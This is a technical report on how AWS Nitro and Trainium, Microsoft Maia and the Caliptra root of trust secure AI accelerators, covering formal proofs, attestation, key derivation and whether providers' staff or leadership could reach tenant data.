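In an account of its commitments to customers who want control over their data, AWS says it added the promise to its standard contract after the review. The current terms, which AWS (2026) last updated in May, state that AWS personnel have no access to a customer's content on Nitro machines and no "technical means or APIs" to read, copy, extract or modify it. Trainium machines are EC2 machines, so the clause should cover them, although it does not mention accelerators.

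The clause gives a customer grounds for a legal claim if an employee reads the customer's data, but no way to find out that this has happened. It also describes what personnel can do with Nitro as it stands, and does not bind Amazon to leave Nitro unchanged. Elsewhere in the terms, Amazon reserves the right to apply upgrades and patches, and customers accept that Amazon may terminate or replace their EC2 resources because of failures, retirement or "other AWS requirements".

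### A proof about part of the hypervisor

NCC Group left the hypervisor out of its review. Amazon has since addressed part of that gap with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which it announced in December 2025 and released in June 2026. The engine is a small program that sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices, so the other parts of the hypervisor cannot read a tenant's data directly. Because the engine is small, Amazon could apply formal verification to it, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification in every possible case, rather than testing a sample of cases.

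*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports proofs that the engine behaves as its specification requires, that its operations always finish, and that it never hits a memory error or other runtime error. It also reports two results that directly concern tenants.

The confidentiality result is about what an observer outside a virtual machine can learn. Suppose that two states of the server, *s* and *t*, differ only in one virtual machine's private data, so that the observer cannot tell them apart. Write this as *s* ≈ *t*. In simplified form, the proof shows that for any covered operation *f*,

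if *s* ≈ *t*, then *f*(*s*) ≈ *f*(*t*)

apart from information that the virtual machine is allowed to release. No covered operation, and so no sequence of them, can turn a difference in secret data into a difference that the observer can see.

The integrity result is about interference. For two different virtual machines *A* and *B*, an operation *f* on *B* leaves the private state of *A* as it was:

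private*A*( *f*(*s*) ) = private*A*( *s* )

Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant program that accepts only valid logical steps, checked the whole argument. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in 2026. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* compares the scale of the work to that of seL4, the project that first showed such proofs were practical for realistic operating systems.

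The proof is strong evidence if its assumptions hold. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* says these include that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The compiler is the program that translates the engine's source code, written in the language Rust, into instructions for the processor. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* says the proof also depends on a formal description of the Graviton5, Amazon's newest server processor. If the real chip differs from that description, the guarantee may fail.

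The engine runs only on machines with Graviton5 host processors, so a Trainium machine with another host gets no benefit. The proofs are also incomplete. Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported at a 2026 conference that the proofs cover the core commands for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility commands and some error handling. The team has not yet verified the management of PCI devices, the class of add-on hardware that includes accelerators. The proofs therefore probably don't cover the part of the engine that matters most for connecting a Trainium chip to the right tenant.

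Saidi writes that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. So far, Amazon has publicly described the results and released some of the tools behind them as open source.

### What a tenant can check

Even a perfect proof applies only to the code that Amazon examined, and a tenant also wants to know what is running on the machine it has rented. Customers could configure a virtual machine to shut out their own administrators, but AWS (2025) acknowledged that they had no way to verify that a given machine had that configuration. In September 2025 the company released EC2 instance attestation, which also works on machines with AI chips.

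The tenant first builds an attestable machine image, a disk image with fixed contents that its virtual machines start from. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends including only trusted software, removing every way to log in, making storage read-only and blocking unwanted network traffic. The tenant keeps a list of the hashes the image should produce.

Nitro provides each virtual machine with NitroTPM, a virtual version of the TPM security chip. When the virtual machine starts, NitroTPM records the hashes of what the machine loads in registers that work like the measured-boot register *R* described earlier. The virtual machine can then obtain a signed report of the hashes and send it to anyone who needs to check them.

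In the talk *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Alex Graf and a colleague from AWS demonstrated the process with a language model application. The model's owner encrypts the model's files with one key, then encrypts that key with a second key held in Amazon's key management service. The service is configured to decrypt the first key only for a virtual machine whose report shows the right hashes. If one of the tenant's administrators changes the software, the hashes change and the model stays encrypted. Two organisations that distrust each other can also use this method, each releasing its secrets only to an image that both have inspected.

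The report covers the start-up process, drivers and software on the tenant's side of the machine. Amazon does not list the Nitro firmware beneath them or the firmware inside a Trainium chip as covered. NitroTPM signs the report, relying on Amazon's hardware and keys. A tenant can verify the signature outside Amazon's cloud, but this proves only that Amazon's system signed the hashes. No other company signs the report, whereas AMD might provide a second signature for Google's planned TPU 8tx.

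Amazon itself uses the same tools in Mantle, the engine that runs AI models for Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock lets customers send prompts to models without renting a machine. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that all Bedrock models run on Mantle. AWS claims that Mantle's design "eliminates any technical means" for its staff to access customer data.

According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Mantle's machines have none of the usual tools for remote login, not even a serial console, and every update to the software that runs the models needs a valid signature. The parts that handle model weights and customers' prompts run in a locked-down environment backed by NitroTPM reports. Prompts are encrypted between the customer and Mantle, and the companies that supply the models cannot see them either.

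In this arrangement, Amazon is both the tenant and the operator. It builds the image, decides which hashes are acceptable and signs the report. Amazon does not describe a way for Bedrock customers to obtain the reports, or a public list of approved software like the one Google publishes for Private AI Compute. A customer who wants to check the machine has to rent one and run a model on it, which requires having the model's weights.

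### Restraining staff and restraining the company

Amazon writes and signs the firmware that shuts out its employees, and can replace it at any time. It can also swap the entire hypervisor while tenants' virtual machines keep running, with little effect on their performance. This helps security because Amazon can fix vulnerabilities across its fleet without waiting for customers to restart. However, Amazon could also use the same process to install firmware that lets its employees in.

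Suppose Amazon's leadership, or a government with power over Amazon, wanted to read the data one tenant was sending to its Trainium chips. Engineers could write a hypervisor that copied the data. Amazon would sign it and distribute it as an update, and the Nitro Controllers would accept it because the signature was genuine. The tenant's attestation report would stay the same because the tenant's own software had not changed. On a Graviton5 machine, the Isolation Engine would be an obstacle, but Amazon also signs its code.

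Outside engineers treat this as a basic condition of using the system. The security firm Trail of Bits examines a related Nitro feature in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) and notes that its users must assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously". Wilson, an Amazon vice-president, also tells his audience that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

Amazon replies that its internal checks make such an update very hard. AWS says that sensitive operations need approval from several people, that separate teams run access control and monitoring, and that "no individual or group could subvert important security controls". It adds that systems like Nitro protect customer data even from "coerced disclosure". Redford and Kuan give this some support. They found that the development process gives neither an administrator nor a Nitro developer a way to slip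 in unauthorised functions. They also argue that it is in Amazon's commercial interest never to have access to customers' data.

The reply is convincing about a rogue engineer and somewhat convincing about an order from above. An employee who receives a secret demand for a tenant's data has no tool for obtaining it. Amazon would have to build one, and any of the many people needed to write, review, approve and release it could object or leak the plan. This makes the data much harder to obtain than in a company where an administrator can log in and copy the files.

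But as with Google's quorums, all these people answer to the same leadership. If "group" includes that leadership, the claim that no group could subvert the controls depends on employees refusing orders, because no technical barrier would stop them from complying. Amazon also does not appear to have published how many people must approve a Nitro firmware release or how it protects the signing key. Google has at least partly described both for Titan.

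Nitro was built to keep tenants' data secret, and it does little to divide control over the chips. Amazon alone approves the firmware, vouches for the machines' identity and can switch them off. Tenants' only real control is in judging attestations for their own software. The design does not limit what Amazon may run on the Trainium chips it keeps for its own use.

Letting outsiders read the Isolation Engine's code would help them judge whether the published version is sound. To restrain Amazon, they would also need to know that its servers run only that version. For that, they would need a report on the Nitro firmware itself, signed with a key that Amazon could not use alone.

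## What has Microsoft disclosed about the security of Maia?

Microsoft has published very little about how it secures Maia, the accelerator it designs for its Azure cloud. Its accounts of the first two generations, Maia 100 and Maia 200, mention security only in passing. Microsoft has also described several security components of Azure servers in general in detail, without linking any of them to Maia.

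Maia carries a growing share of Microsoft's AI work. Microsoft announced in *Maia 200* (January 2026) that the second-generation chip was already in use near Des Moines, Iowa, and would run models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for Microsoft's own products and its Foundry service. In October, Borkar and Dighe presented a third generation in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026). Starting in 2027, Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips and make them the main system for running AI models in its own products, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

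### Maia 100: a labelled block and an encrypted network

The best evidence of security hardware inside a Maia chip comes from a Hot Chips conference talk, *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024). The slides include a diagram of the chip with a block labelled "Security Management", but do not explain it. A block with that name could contain a root of trust, manage encryption keys, or do both.

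Their slides are more specific about the network that joins Maia 100 chips, which has a built-in encryption engine "to help protect user data". The engine supports AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and reveals tampering. Large AI models must be split across many chips, so much sensitive data crosses this network. If Microsoft has the engine switched on, anyone who taps a cable between two chips gets only scrambled data. The slides do not cover where the keys come from or which staff could obtain them.

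ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024), written live during the talk, makes a stronger claim, that the chip has "confidential compute capabilities". Confidential computing means protecting data inside a trusted execution environment. The phrase is not in the text of the slides, so the reporter may have heard a speaker use it or inferred it from the security block.

Even if the speaker did say it, customers could not use the hardware support without suitable firmware and drivers, and a way to check attestation reports. Microsoft's other presentations from the period give no sign that it offered confidential computing on Maia. *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, an undated slide deck from about 2024 by Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, marks Maia 100 as "Internal" and uses Nvidia's H100 to illustrate confidential AI. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*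 (Kelly, 2025) lists machines with the H100 as generally available among Azure's confidential computing services, but does not list Maia.

### Maia 200: more detail, except on security

Dighe and Levin (2026) described the second Maia chip at length in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, published when Microsoft announced it. They cover its arithmetic units, its 272 megabytes of on-chip memory, and a network that can join 6,144 accelerators. They do not mention a root of trust, attestation or memory encryption, or say whether the new network keeps the encryption engine that Maia 100 had.

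Two of the features they do describe bear on control of the chip. First, Maia 200 carries management traffic inside the chip on a separate path from the data, so engineers can still reach a chip that is overloaded or failing. Dighe and Levin present this as an aid to recovery and monitoring, and do not list the commands that the path accepts. Second, Microsoft updates Maia's firmware through Azure's control plane, the software it uses to manage the whole cloud. The updates reach the entire fleet with little or no interruption to running work. Microsoft could also use this process to distribute altered firmware, as Amazon could with Nitro.

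The January announcement mentions the chip's security only once, in a statement that integration with the control plane delivers "security, telemetry, diagnostics and management capabilities" for chips and racks. That is too general to support any conclusion about how the chip starts.

Microsoft returned to Hot Chips in August 2026 to present Maia 200, and ServeTheHome expected the talk to be the company's deepest look yet at the chip. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) goes through the talk slide by slide, covering computing, memory, networking, software and performance, and reports no slide on security. This was also a live report, so it may have missed a spoken remark.

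### What Azure's security parts would do for a Maia server

An accelerator's security also depends on the server around it. According to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*, each Maia 200 server holds four accelerators and one Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own general-purpose processor. Microsoft has described four components that could protect such a server.

Cerberus, which Microsoft contributed to the Open Compute Project in 2017, is a root of trust for a server's firmware. Each Cerberus chip has its own identity and a certificate chain leading back to a Microsoft certificate authority. According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, Cerberus checks the server's firmware against a manifest, a list of authorised versions, and sends measurements to a central Host Attestation Service. The service determines whether the machine may join Azure's fleet and run customers' work. The measurements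 can cover the host, its management controller and all its peripherals.

Cerberus could therefore keep a Maia server out of the fleet if its accelerators had unfamiliar firmware. Microsoft says Cerberus addresses threats including malicious insiders with administrative privileges or access to the hardware. But Microsoft runs the certificate authority and the attestation service, and presumably decides what goes on the manifest, so Cerberus protects against individual employees much more than against the company itself.

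Cerberus's usefulness for accelerators would depend on where their measurements come from. A Maia chip that measures its own firmware in hardware and signs the result would give Cerberus good evidence, but if ordinary software on the chip reports the firmware version, altered firmware could report the approved one. Microsoft helped found Caliptra to provide trustworthy measurements from inside a chip, but does not mention it in its accounts of Maia 100 and 200.

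Hydra, a baseboard management controller that Microsoft designed with the chip company Nuvoton, protects a different route into the server. Russinovich and Kelly, who introduced it in 2022, said these controllers are attractive targets because they have privileged connections for extracting debugging data from processors. An attacker who takes over the controller can bypass the usual defences. Hydra has a root of trust on the same silicon that monitors the rest of the controller and restricts which connections it can use. The root of trust can open a debugging connection temporarily, and only after the controller has attested to its own state. If Maia's debugging connections ran through Hydra, a technician who had tampered with the controller would be unable to use them.

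The third component, Azure Boost, moves Azure's management software onto a separate controller, much as Amazon's Nitro Cards do. It also controls which systems can access Azure. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* states that only systems with a verified and approved security configuration get access. On a Maia server, Boost could isolate the management software from whatever runs on the Cobalt processor and block the machine from connecting if it failed Boost's checks.

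In November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated Boost with TDISP, a protocol that lets a confidential virtual machine check a device before giving it access to protected memory. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) reports speeds of up to 400 gigabits per second. An accelerator could in principle use the same protocol, much as Google plans for its TPU 8tx. But the demonstration used Boost and machines with Intel's confidential computing, whereas Maia 200 has a Cobalt host.

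The Azure Integrated HSM is a Microsoft chip that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them, so that other software can use a key without seeing it. Cloud companies usually keep such hardware security modules (HSMs) in central clusters, which servers contact over the network, but Microsoft puts one inside each server. It could hold the key to a model's weights, so that an employee who copied a Maia server's disk would get only encrypted files. It could not protect the weights once the server had decrypted them and loaded them into an accelerator.

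Microsoft has not documented that Maia systems have any of these four parts. The Integrated HSM is the most likely to be there, because Kelly's slides say Microsoft put it in "all new Azure servers in 2025". Maia 200 arrived after that, and it would be odd to exempt the machines that run some of the company's most valuable models. Dighe and Levin write that Microsoft designed Maia 200 alongside Azure's GPU systems, with the same racks and management tools. Maia servers therefore probably have at least some of the standard security parts, or equivalents.

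### An earlier prototype on another company's chip

Microsoft's researchers have built much stronger protection into another company's accelerator. With engineers from Graphcore, a British AI chip company, they added a trusted execution environment to its GC200 processor. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the result, IPU Trusted Extensions, or ITX. (IPU is Graphcore's name for its accelerators.) The researchers say the chip, which dates from 2020, was the first AI accelerator to support confidential computing.

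The design assumes that an attacker controls all of the server's software and has physical access to the machine. Its root of trust is a separate chip on the accelerator board, the Confidential Compute Unit. Like Google's Titan, this unit generates its own secret and mixes measurements of its firmware into its keys, so altered firmware cannot sign reports with the original attestation key.

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a demanding case where several organisations train a model together without trusting one another or the cloud provider.

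1. The model's developer compiles the training program on its own computer, encrypts it, and writes a manifest that describes the job.
2. Each organisation that contributes data encrypts that data with a key of its own. All of them upload their encrypted files to the server.
3. The root of trust switches the accelerator into a trusted mode, which shuts the server out of its memory and settings. It wipes the memory and measures the settings.
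4. The root of trust signs an attestation report that covers the settings, the manifest and the identities of the participants.
5. Each participant checks the report. If satisfied, it sends the root of trust its decryption key, in a form that nobody else can read.
6. Encryption engines at the edge of the chip decrypt the program and data on the way in, and encrypt everything on the way out.
7. At the end, the chip encrypts the trained model with a key available only to the recipients named in the manifest.

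The participants also control whether an interrupted job can continue. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can restart. In ITX, each of the *m* participants contributes a secret random number *n*, and the root of trust combines the numbers into the key that encrypts the checkpoints. In simplified form,

*K*(checkpoint) = F( *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₘ )

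Restarting from a checkpoint requires the root of trust to compute the same key again, which it can do only if every participant agrees. The participants therefore share control, but only over one training job. The server can still end the job at any time, and the chip's manufacturer still signs the firmware and the device certificates.

The protection took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed standard training jobs by under 5%. ITX was up to 17 times faster than doing the work inside the trusted execution environment of an AMD server processor.

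Some of this low overhead came from the GC200's unusual design. It has about 900 megabytes of memory on the chip, so programs need no encryption between the cores and their working memory. The compiler also fixes every movement of data in advance, which leaves an untrusted server little to interfere with. ServeTheHome reports that software also fixes Maia 200's data flow when it compiles a program. But Maia 200 has much less memory on the chip and relies on 216 gigabytes of separate memory in the same package. In ITX's threat model, the contents of the chip's package are trusted, so a Maia version might not have to encrypt that memory either, unless Microsoft wanted protection from someone able to open the package.

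The prototype was physically vulnerable because its discrete root of trust left wiring exposed and the links between accelerators were unencrypted. Vaswani and colleagues proposed to fix these weaknesses by moving the root of trust onto the accelerator and adding encryption engines to the links. Maia 100 encrypts its links with AES-GCM, but that method is so widely used that it does not show that Maia's design is based on ITX.

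In 2023, the researchers wrote that "significant work remains" before ITX could go into production. Microsoft has not presented Maia 100 or Maia 200 as a product of that work, or described an equivalent in its accounts of the two chips. ITX shows what Microsoft's researchers could build into an accelerator in 2020, but it is not evidence of what Maia contains.

### What outsiders can conclude

Maia may well have secure boot, device identities and a full root of trust despite the lack of documentation. Microsoft has used the chip mainly for its own services, so no buyers have needed a security manual, and companies often keep such details private.

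Microsoft manages Maia's firmware centrally, and Azure has a system for keeping machines with unapproved firmware out of its fleet. Outsiders do not know whether a Maia chip itself rejects firmware without a valid signature, or whether it blocks old versions with known flaws. Microsoft has also not said in its accounts of the two chips who holds the signing key or how many people must approve a release.

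If a Maia server contains Cerberus, the server can prove to Microsoft that it is genuine. That would not prove the identity of the individual accelerators inside it, each of which would need its own key and certificate.

Microsoft has disclosed least about operator access. In its accounts of Maia 100 and 200, it makes no promise like Amazon's for Nitro machines or Google's for its hardened TPU machines. Xu and Ramakrishnan's slides list a debugger and a crash analysis tool among Maia's software. Engineers need such tools, but crash records can expose users' data, a risk that the reviewers of Google's Private AI Compute also checked. Microsoft may disable or restrict the tools on production machines, but the slides give no rules for their use.

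Microsoft could use two existing programs to let outsiders check more. In 2023, it set up OCP SAFE with Google and the Open Compute Project. Under this program, approved security firms review a manufacturer's firmware and issue endorsements that others can verify. Microsoft also runs a Code Transparency Service, which records firmware in a ledger whose entries nobody can alter. If Microsoft published a review of Maia's firmware and a ledger entry for each release, outsiders could see which versions an independent firm had examined. They would still need attestation reports from the chips to know that Microsoft was running those versions.

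Most customers cannot request such a report yet, because they use Maia through Copilot or a model in Foundry and have no direct access to a Maia machine. OpenAI has more at stake, since Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Maia 200 and the weights have to be on those machines. OpenAI may have privately negotiated technical checks or inspection rights, but Microsoft does not mention any in its accounts of the chip.

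## How does Caliptra start, identify and vouch for a chip?

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a vendor builds into a larger chip, such as a CPU, an accelerator or a drive controller. The project has published its full design, down to the order in which the start-up code erases each key, whereas Amazon and Microsoft have not published how a root of trust inside Trainium or Maia would work. The CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to adopt Caliptra's circuits and firmware unmodified. Each vendor supplies the parts that depend on its own chip and factory, including the fuses and some of the defences against physical attack.

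### A small computer inside the chip

Caliptra's processor is VeeR EL2, a simple 32-bit core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the core has 256 kilobytes of memory for instructions and another 256 for data. The first code it runs is stored in read-only memory. Cryptographic engines, a key store and a set of registers for measurements surround the core. The rest of the chip cannot access the core directly and communicates with it through a mailbox, a shared buffer with fixed rules about who may write and when.

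Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates, the elementary circuits of a chip. About 62% of this logic performs cryptography or stores and moves keys. Kelly's slides include a breakdown, and these are its largest single parts:

| Part | Gates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adams Bridge | 521,368 | Cryptography that should resist quantum computers |
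| Elliptic-curve engine | 270,156 | Conventional digital signatures |
| Control unit's processor | 131,826 | Runs the chip vendor's own management firmware |
| Caliptra's processor | 117,796 | Runs Caliptra's firmware |
| Chip interfaces | 116,899 | Connect Caliptra to the rest of the chip |
| Key vault | 84,576 | Holds keys where firmware cannot read them |

The CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip, so its size is unlikely to deter accelerator makers.

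The key vault limits the damage that a bug in Caliptra's own firmware can do. According to the Hot Chips presentation, firmware gets only a handle to each key, never the key itself. Firmware can have an engine sign something with the key in a given slot, and the vault can restrict a key to one purpose, such as signing. The measurement registers have similar protection. Firmware can add to them but cannot set them to a chosen value, and when it requests a signature over them, the hardware selects the key. An attacker who took over the firmware could therefore misuse some keys while the chip was running, but could not copy them for use elsewhere.

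### Passive mode: recording what the chip loads

A vendor can build Caliptra into a chip in two ways. In passive mode, the only one available in the first generation, the chip's own boot code controls startup and Caliptra records it.

1. When the power comes on, the chip's boot code and Caliptra's code both start from read-only memory. Caliptra tests its cryptographic engines and derives its first keys.
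2. The chip's boot code waits for Caliptra to signal that it is ready for firmware.
3. The boot code passes Caliptra's firmware through the mailbox. Caliptra checks the signatures on it, measures it and runs it. If the vendor wants to load some other firmware first, the boot code has to send Caliptra a hash of that firmware before running it.
4. Each piece of the chip's firmware then loads and checks the next piece, and sends its hash to Caliptra before letting it run.
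5. Once the chip is up, Caliptra signs reports of these hashes on request.

Caliptra can store only eight hashes until its own firmware is running. If a chip needs to record more before then, attestation is unavailable until the chip's next full restart.

In this mode, Caliptra can refuse only its own firmware. If the chip's boot code loads a malicious program for the accelerator's compute cores, Caliptra records the program's hash but doesn't stop it from running. The vendor may well have built signature checks into the boot code, but these form a separate secure boot system whose keys and rules the vendor chooses.

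The record's accuracy also depends on the code that supplies it. Caliptra measures its own firmware directly, but it has to accept the hashes that the rest of the chip sends. The CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure in that entry. A verifier therefore has to trust the chip's own boot code as well as Caliptra. That code is normally in read-only memory, so an attacker could not easily change it, but the vendor writes it and does not have to make it open source.

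### Subsystem mode: permission to run

Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra becomes the root of trust for the whole chip. According to the Hot Chips engineers, the first generation could respond to requests from the rest of the chip but could not start an exchange. The newer hardware can fetch data from elsewhere in the chip, hash it and write it to a destination.

This mode adds standard parts around Caliptra, including a fuse controller and an interface for receiving firmware. The most important is the manufacturer control unit, a second small processor that runs the chip vendor's own management firmware. It sets up the chip, controls resets and applies the vendor's security policies. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires that the control unit have no cryptographic functions of its own, so it relies on Caliptra for every signature check.

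The start-up sequence is as follows.

1. The control unit and Caliptra start from read-only memory. Hardware moves the secret fuse values into Caliptra, and no code on either processor can read them on a production chip.
2. A component elsewhere in the server, typically the baseboard management controller, sends Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checks and runs it.
3. The same component sends a manifest, a signed list of the firmware that the chip may run, with a hash for each item. Caliptra checks the signature and records the manifest's hash.
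4. The control unit's firmware arrives next. Caliptra writes it into a part of the control unit's memory that only Caliptra can reach at this stage, hashes it there and compares the result with the manifest.
5. If the hashes match, Caliptra opens the memory and sets a "go" bit. The control unit starts to run its firmware.
6. The control unit fetches the firmware for the chip's other processors and streams each item through Caliptra's hash engine. Caliptra sets a separate go bit for each item that matches the manifest.

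A file that is missing from the manifest gets no go bit. Caliptra can therefore refuse firmware in subsystem mode, whereas in passive mode it can only record evidence for someone else to act on. Anyone who wants to veto what an accelerator runs needs a chip in subsystem mode or another mechanism that enforces signatures.

The refusal is stronger for some firmware than for others. Caliptra's own hardware guards the control unit's memory, so the fourth and fifth steps depend less on the vendor. For everything in the sixth step, which would include the firmware of an accelerator's compute cores, each go bit drives a wire, and the vendor has to design the chip so that nothing runs until the wire changes. The CHIPS Alliance recommends ways to do this but leaves any circuitry outside the subsystem to the vendor. To know whether Caliptra can stop unapproved code from reaching the compute cores,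 a buyer would therefore need to see how the vendor connected the wires, not just a data sheet that mentions subsystem mode.

The operator's management controller normally delivers the firmware files at every start, so the operator can keep the chip from starting by withholding them. The operator cannot get its own files accepted unless it can also sign a manifest.

### From a scrambled secret to a chain of keys

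Caliptra creates its device identity with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a Trusted Computing Group standard. In DICE, each layer of software gets a secret that depends on the previous layer's secret and a measurement of the new layer, much as Titan mixes its firmware's identity into its keys.

The starting point is the unique device secret, a random value that the factory burns into each chip's fuses in scrambled form. Only Caliptra's hardware has the key to unscramble it. A whole product line may share the same key, although the CHIPS Alliance prefers one derived from tiny physical differences between individual chips. It warns vendors to treat any shared secret as having little value. Somebody in the supply chain could take one chip apart to read the secret, and nobody would notice that a single chip was missing.

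The CHIPS Alliance's specification for the read-only code gives each later step exactly. In simplified form, without the text labels that keep the steps distinct:

*S*(IDevID) = F( *U* )

*S*(LDevID) = F( *S*(IDevID), *E* )

*S*(AliasFMC) = F( *S*(LDevID), *P* )

*S*(AliasRT) = F( *S*(AliasFMC), *r* )

The symbols have these meanings:

- *U* is the unscrambled device secret.
- *E* is the field entropy, random data that the chip's owner can add.
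- *P* is a measurement of the chip's settings and of the first layer of Caliptra's firmware.
- *r* is the hash of the second layer, the runtime firmware that handles requests while the chip is in use.
- F is a one-way function built from a keyed hash. Its first input acts as the key. Anyone who has all the inputs can compute the result, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the key.
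- Each *S* is a layer's secret, from which Caliptra generates that layer's key pair. The same secret always gives the same pair.

IDevID, the initial device identity, is the manufacturer's identity for the chip and stays fixed for the chip's life. LDevID, the local device identity, changes when the owner adds field entropy. AliasFMC belongs to the first mutable code, the first firmware layer that an update can change, and AliasRT belongs to the runtime firmware.

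The measurement *P* comes from the same kind of register as the *R* of measured boot. Caliptra clears the register and extends it four times:

*P* = H( H( H( H( 0 ‖ *c* ) ‖ *v* ) ‖ *w* ) ‖ *f* )

Here *c* is a list of settings, including the chip's lifecycle stage, whether debug access is open, and the security version numbers. *v* and *w* are hashes of the vendor's and the owner's public keys, and *f* is the hash of the first firmware layer. Replacing the owner's key therefore changes the AliasFMC key even if the firmware stays the same.

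Caliptra has a chain of certificates as well as a chain of secrets. At the factory, the vendor's certificate authority signs a certificate for the IDevID public key. At each start, the IDevID private key signs the LDevID certificate, the LDevID key signs the AliasFMC certificate, and the AliasFMC key signs the AliasRT certificate. The AliasRT key can then certify further keys for the rest of the chip to use. The certificates for those keys, which a tenant would care about most, contain the hashes of the accelerator's own firmware.

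Caliptra erases the IDevID private key as soon as it has signed the LDevID certificate, and erases the LDevID private key one step later. The first firmware layer does not pass its own secret and private key to the runtime firmware. An attacker who takes over the runtime firmware therefore finds no key that could certify a different version as genuine.

### Changing one byte

If someone changes one byte of the first firmware layer and nobody signs the altered version, Caliptra's read-only code finds that the firmware's hash no longer matches the signed header and refuses to run it, so no new keys are created.

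Now suppose the altered version has all the signatures it needs, and the chip restarts with it. The new hash *f* differs completely from the old one, with these results:

| Item | After the change |
|---|---|
| Device secret *U* and field entropy *E* | Same |
| IDevID key and certificate | Same |
| LDevID key and certificate | Same |
| Measurement *P* | Different |
| AliasFMC key | Different |
| AliasFMC certificate | Contains the new public key and the new *f*; the same LDevID key signs it |
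| AliasRT key | Different, although the runtime firmware has not changed |
| AliasRT certificate | Contains the new public key and the old runtime hash; the new AliasFMC key signs it |
| Keys for the rest of the chip | Different |

A verifier can still tell that this is the same chip, because the IDevID and LDevID keys have not changed. It can also detect that the chip started differently, and will reject the report unless the new *f* is on its list of known good values. The altered firmware cannot pass as the old version, because it would need the old AliasFMC key, which only the old *f* produces.

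A change to the accelerator's own firmware leaves Caliptra's four keys the same and alters only the keys and certificates that Caliptra issues for the rest of the chip.

The same property would be a nuisance for a chip that stores encrypted data, since any update would put the old keys out of reach. Caliptra's read-only code therefore also derives a ladder of keys that depends on the security version number instead of the exact firmware:

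*K*(*n*) = F( *K*(*n* + 1) )

Applying F once gives the key for the next older version. Firmware can therefore access secrets tied to its own version or an older one, but not a newer one, as with Titan's version keys. Caliptra also ties the ladder to the chip's debug state, so enabling debug access changes every key in the ladder.

### Updates without a restart

Cloud companies prefer to update firmware while machines keep running, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware this way, but not its first firmware layer, because new AliasFMC keys would need a certificate from an LDevID key that no longer exists. Live updates complicate attestation because a report on the current version doesn't show what ran earlier.

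Take three versions of the runtime firmware, with hashes *a*, *b* and *c*, of which *b* has a serious flaw. Chip 1 went from the first version to the third by way of the flawed one, and chip 2 skipped it. Both now run the same firmware. Caliptra distinguishes them by keeping two registers, one for the current version and one that accumulates every version since the last full restart. In simplified form, the second register holds

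chip 1: H( H( H( 0 ‖ *a* ) ‖ *b* ) ‖ *c* )

chip 2: H( H( 0 ‖ *a* ) ‖ *c* )

To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number and receives the certificates, a log of the updates and the random number signed with the last key in the chain. The verifier decides whether it trusts the identity at the bottom of the chain. It then compares the hash of each firmware layer with known good values and recomputes the register from the log. The log doesn't need protection because a false entry would produce the wrong register value.

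The CHIPS Alliance considers the case where an attacker took control of the flawed version while it ran. Caliptra keeps the measurements of other parts of the chip in ordinary memory, so the attacker could have altered them, but could not have removed *b* from the register. A cautious verifier would therefore reject chip 1 until it restarts.

### How debug access shows up

Chips usually provide debug access, with its risk to tenants' data, through a port called JTAG. In a production chip, Caliptra's port is closed.

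In subsystem mode, anyone requesting debug access must pass a challenge. Caliptra sends its device identifier and a random number. The requester returns both, along with signatures from two different algorithms and the matching public keys. Caliptra checks a hash of the public keys against one stored in the chip, then verifies the signatures. The chip can hold different keys for up to eight levels of access, and the vendor decides what each level opens. Because the signatures cover the identifier and the random number, nobody can reuse them on another chip or in a later challenge.

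Before the debug port opens, the hardware wipes the key vault and replaces the device secret, the field entropy and the unscrambling key with known debug values. An engineer can then inspect a working processor but not the chip's real keys. Closing the port again requires a full restart.

A verifier can tell when a chip has started with debug access open. The chip's AliasFMC certificate contains a flag marked DEBUG, and the setting also enters the measurement *P*. More importantly, all the chip's keys descend from a debug value instead of *U*. Anyone who knows that value could produce a certificate without the flag, but its chain would lead back to a debug identity instead of the one the vendor certified, so a careful verifier would still reject it.

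This protection depends on the chip signalling its debug state to Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to enter a debug state whenever the chip does. A vendor that added a debugging route without connecting it to Caliptra could read tenants' data while the reports still looked normal. Caliptra's published design cannot rule this out, because the fault would lie in the vendor's part of the chip.

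### A secret stolen at the factory

Everything above assumes that only the chip has *U*. Someone who copied *U* at the factory could use an ordinary computer to derive the IDevID key and every later key for any firmware they chose. They could then pose as the chip and attest to clean firmware while the real chip ran something else.

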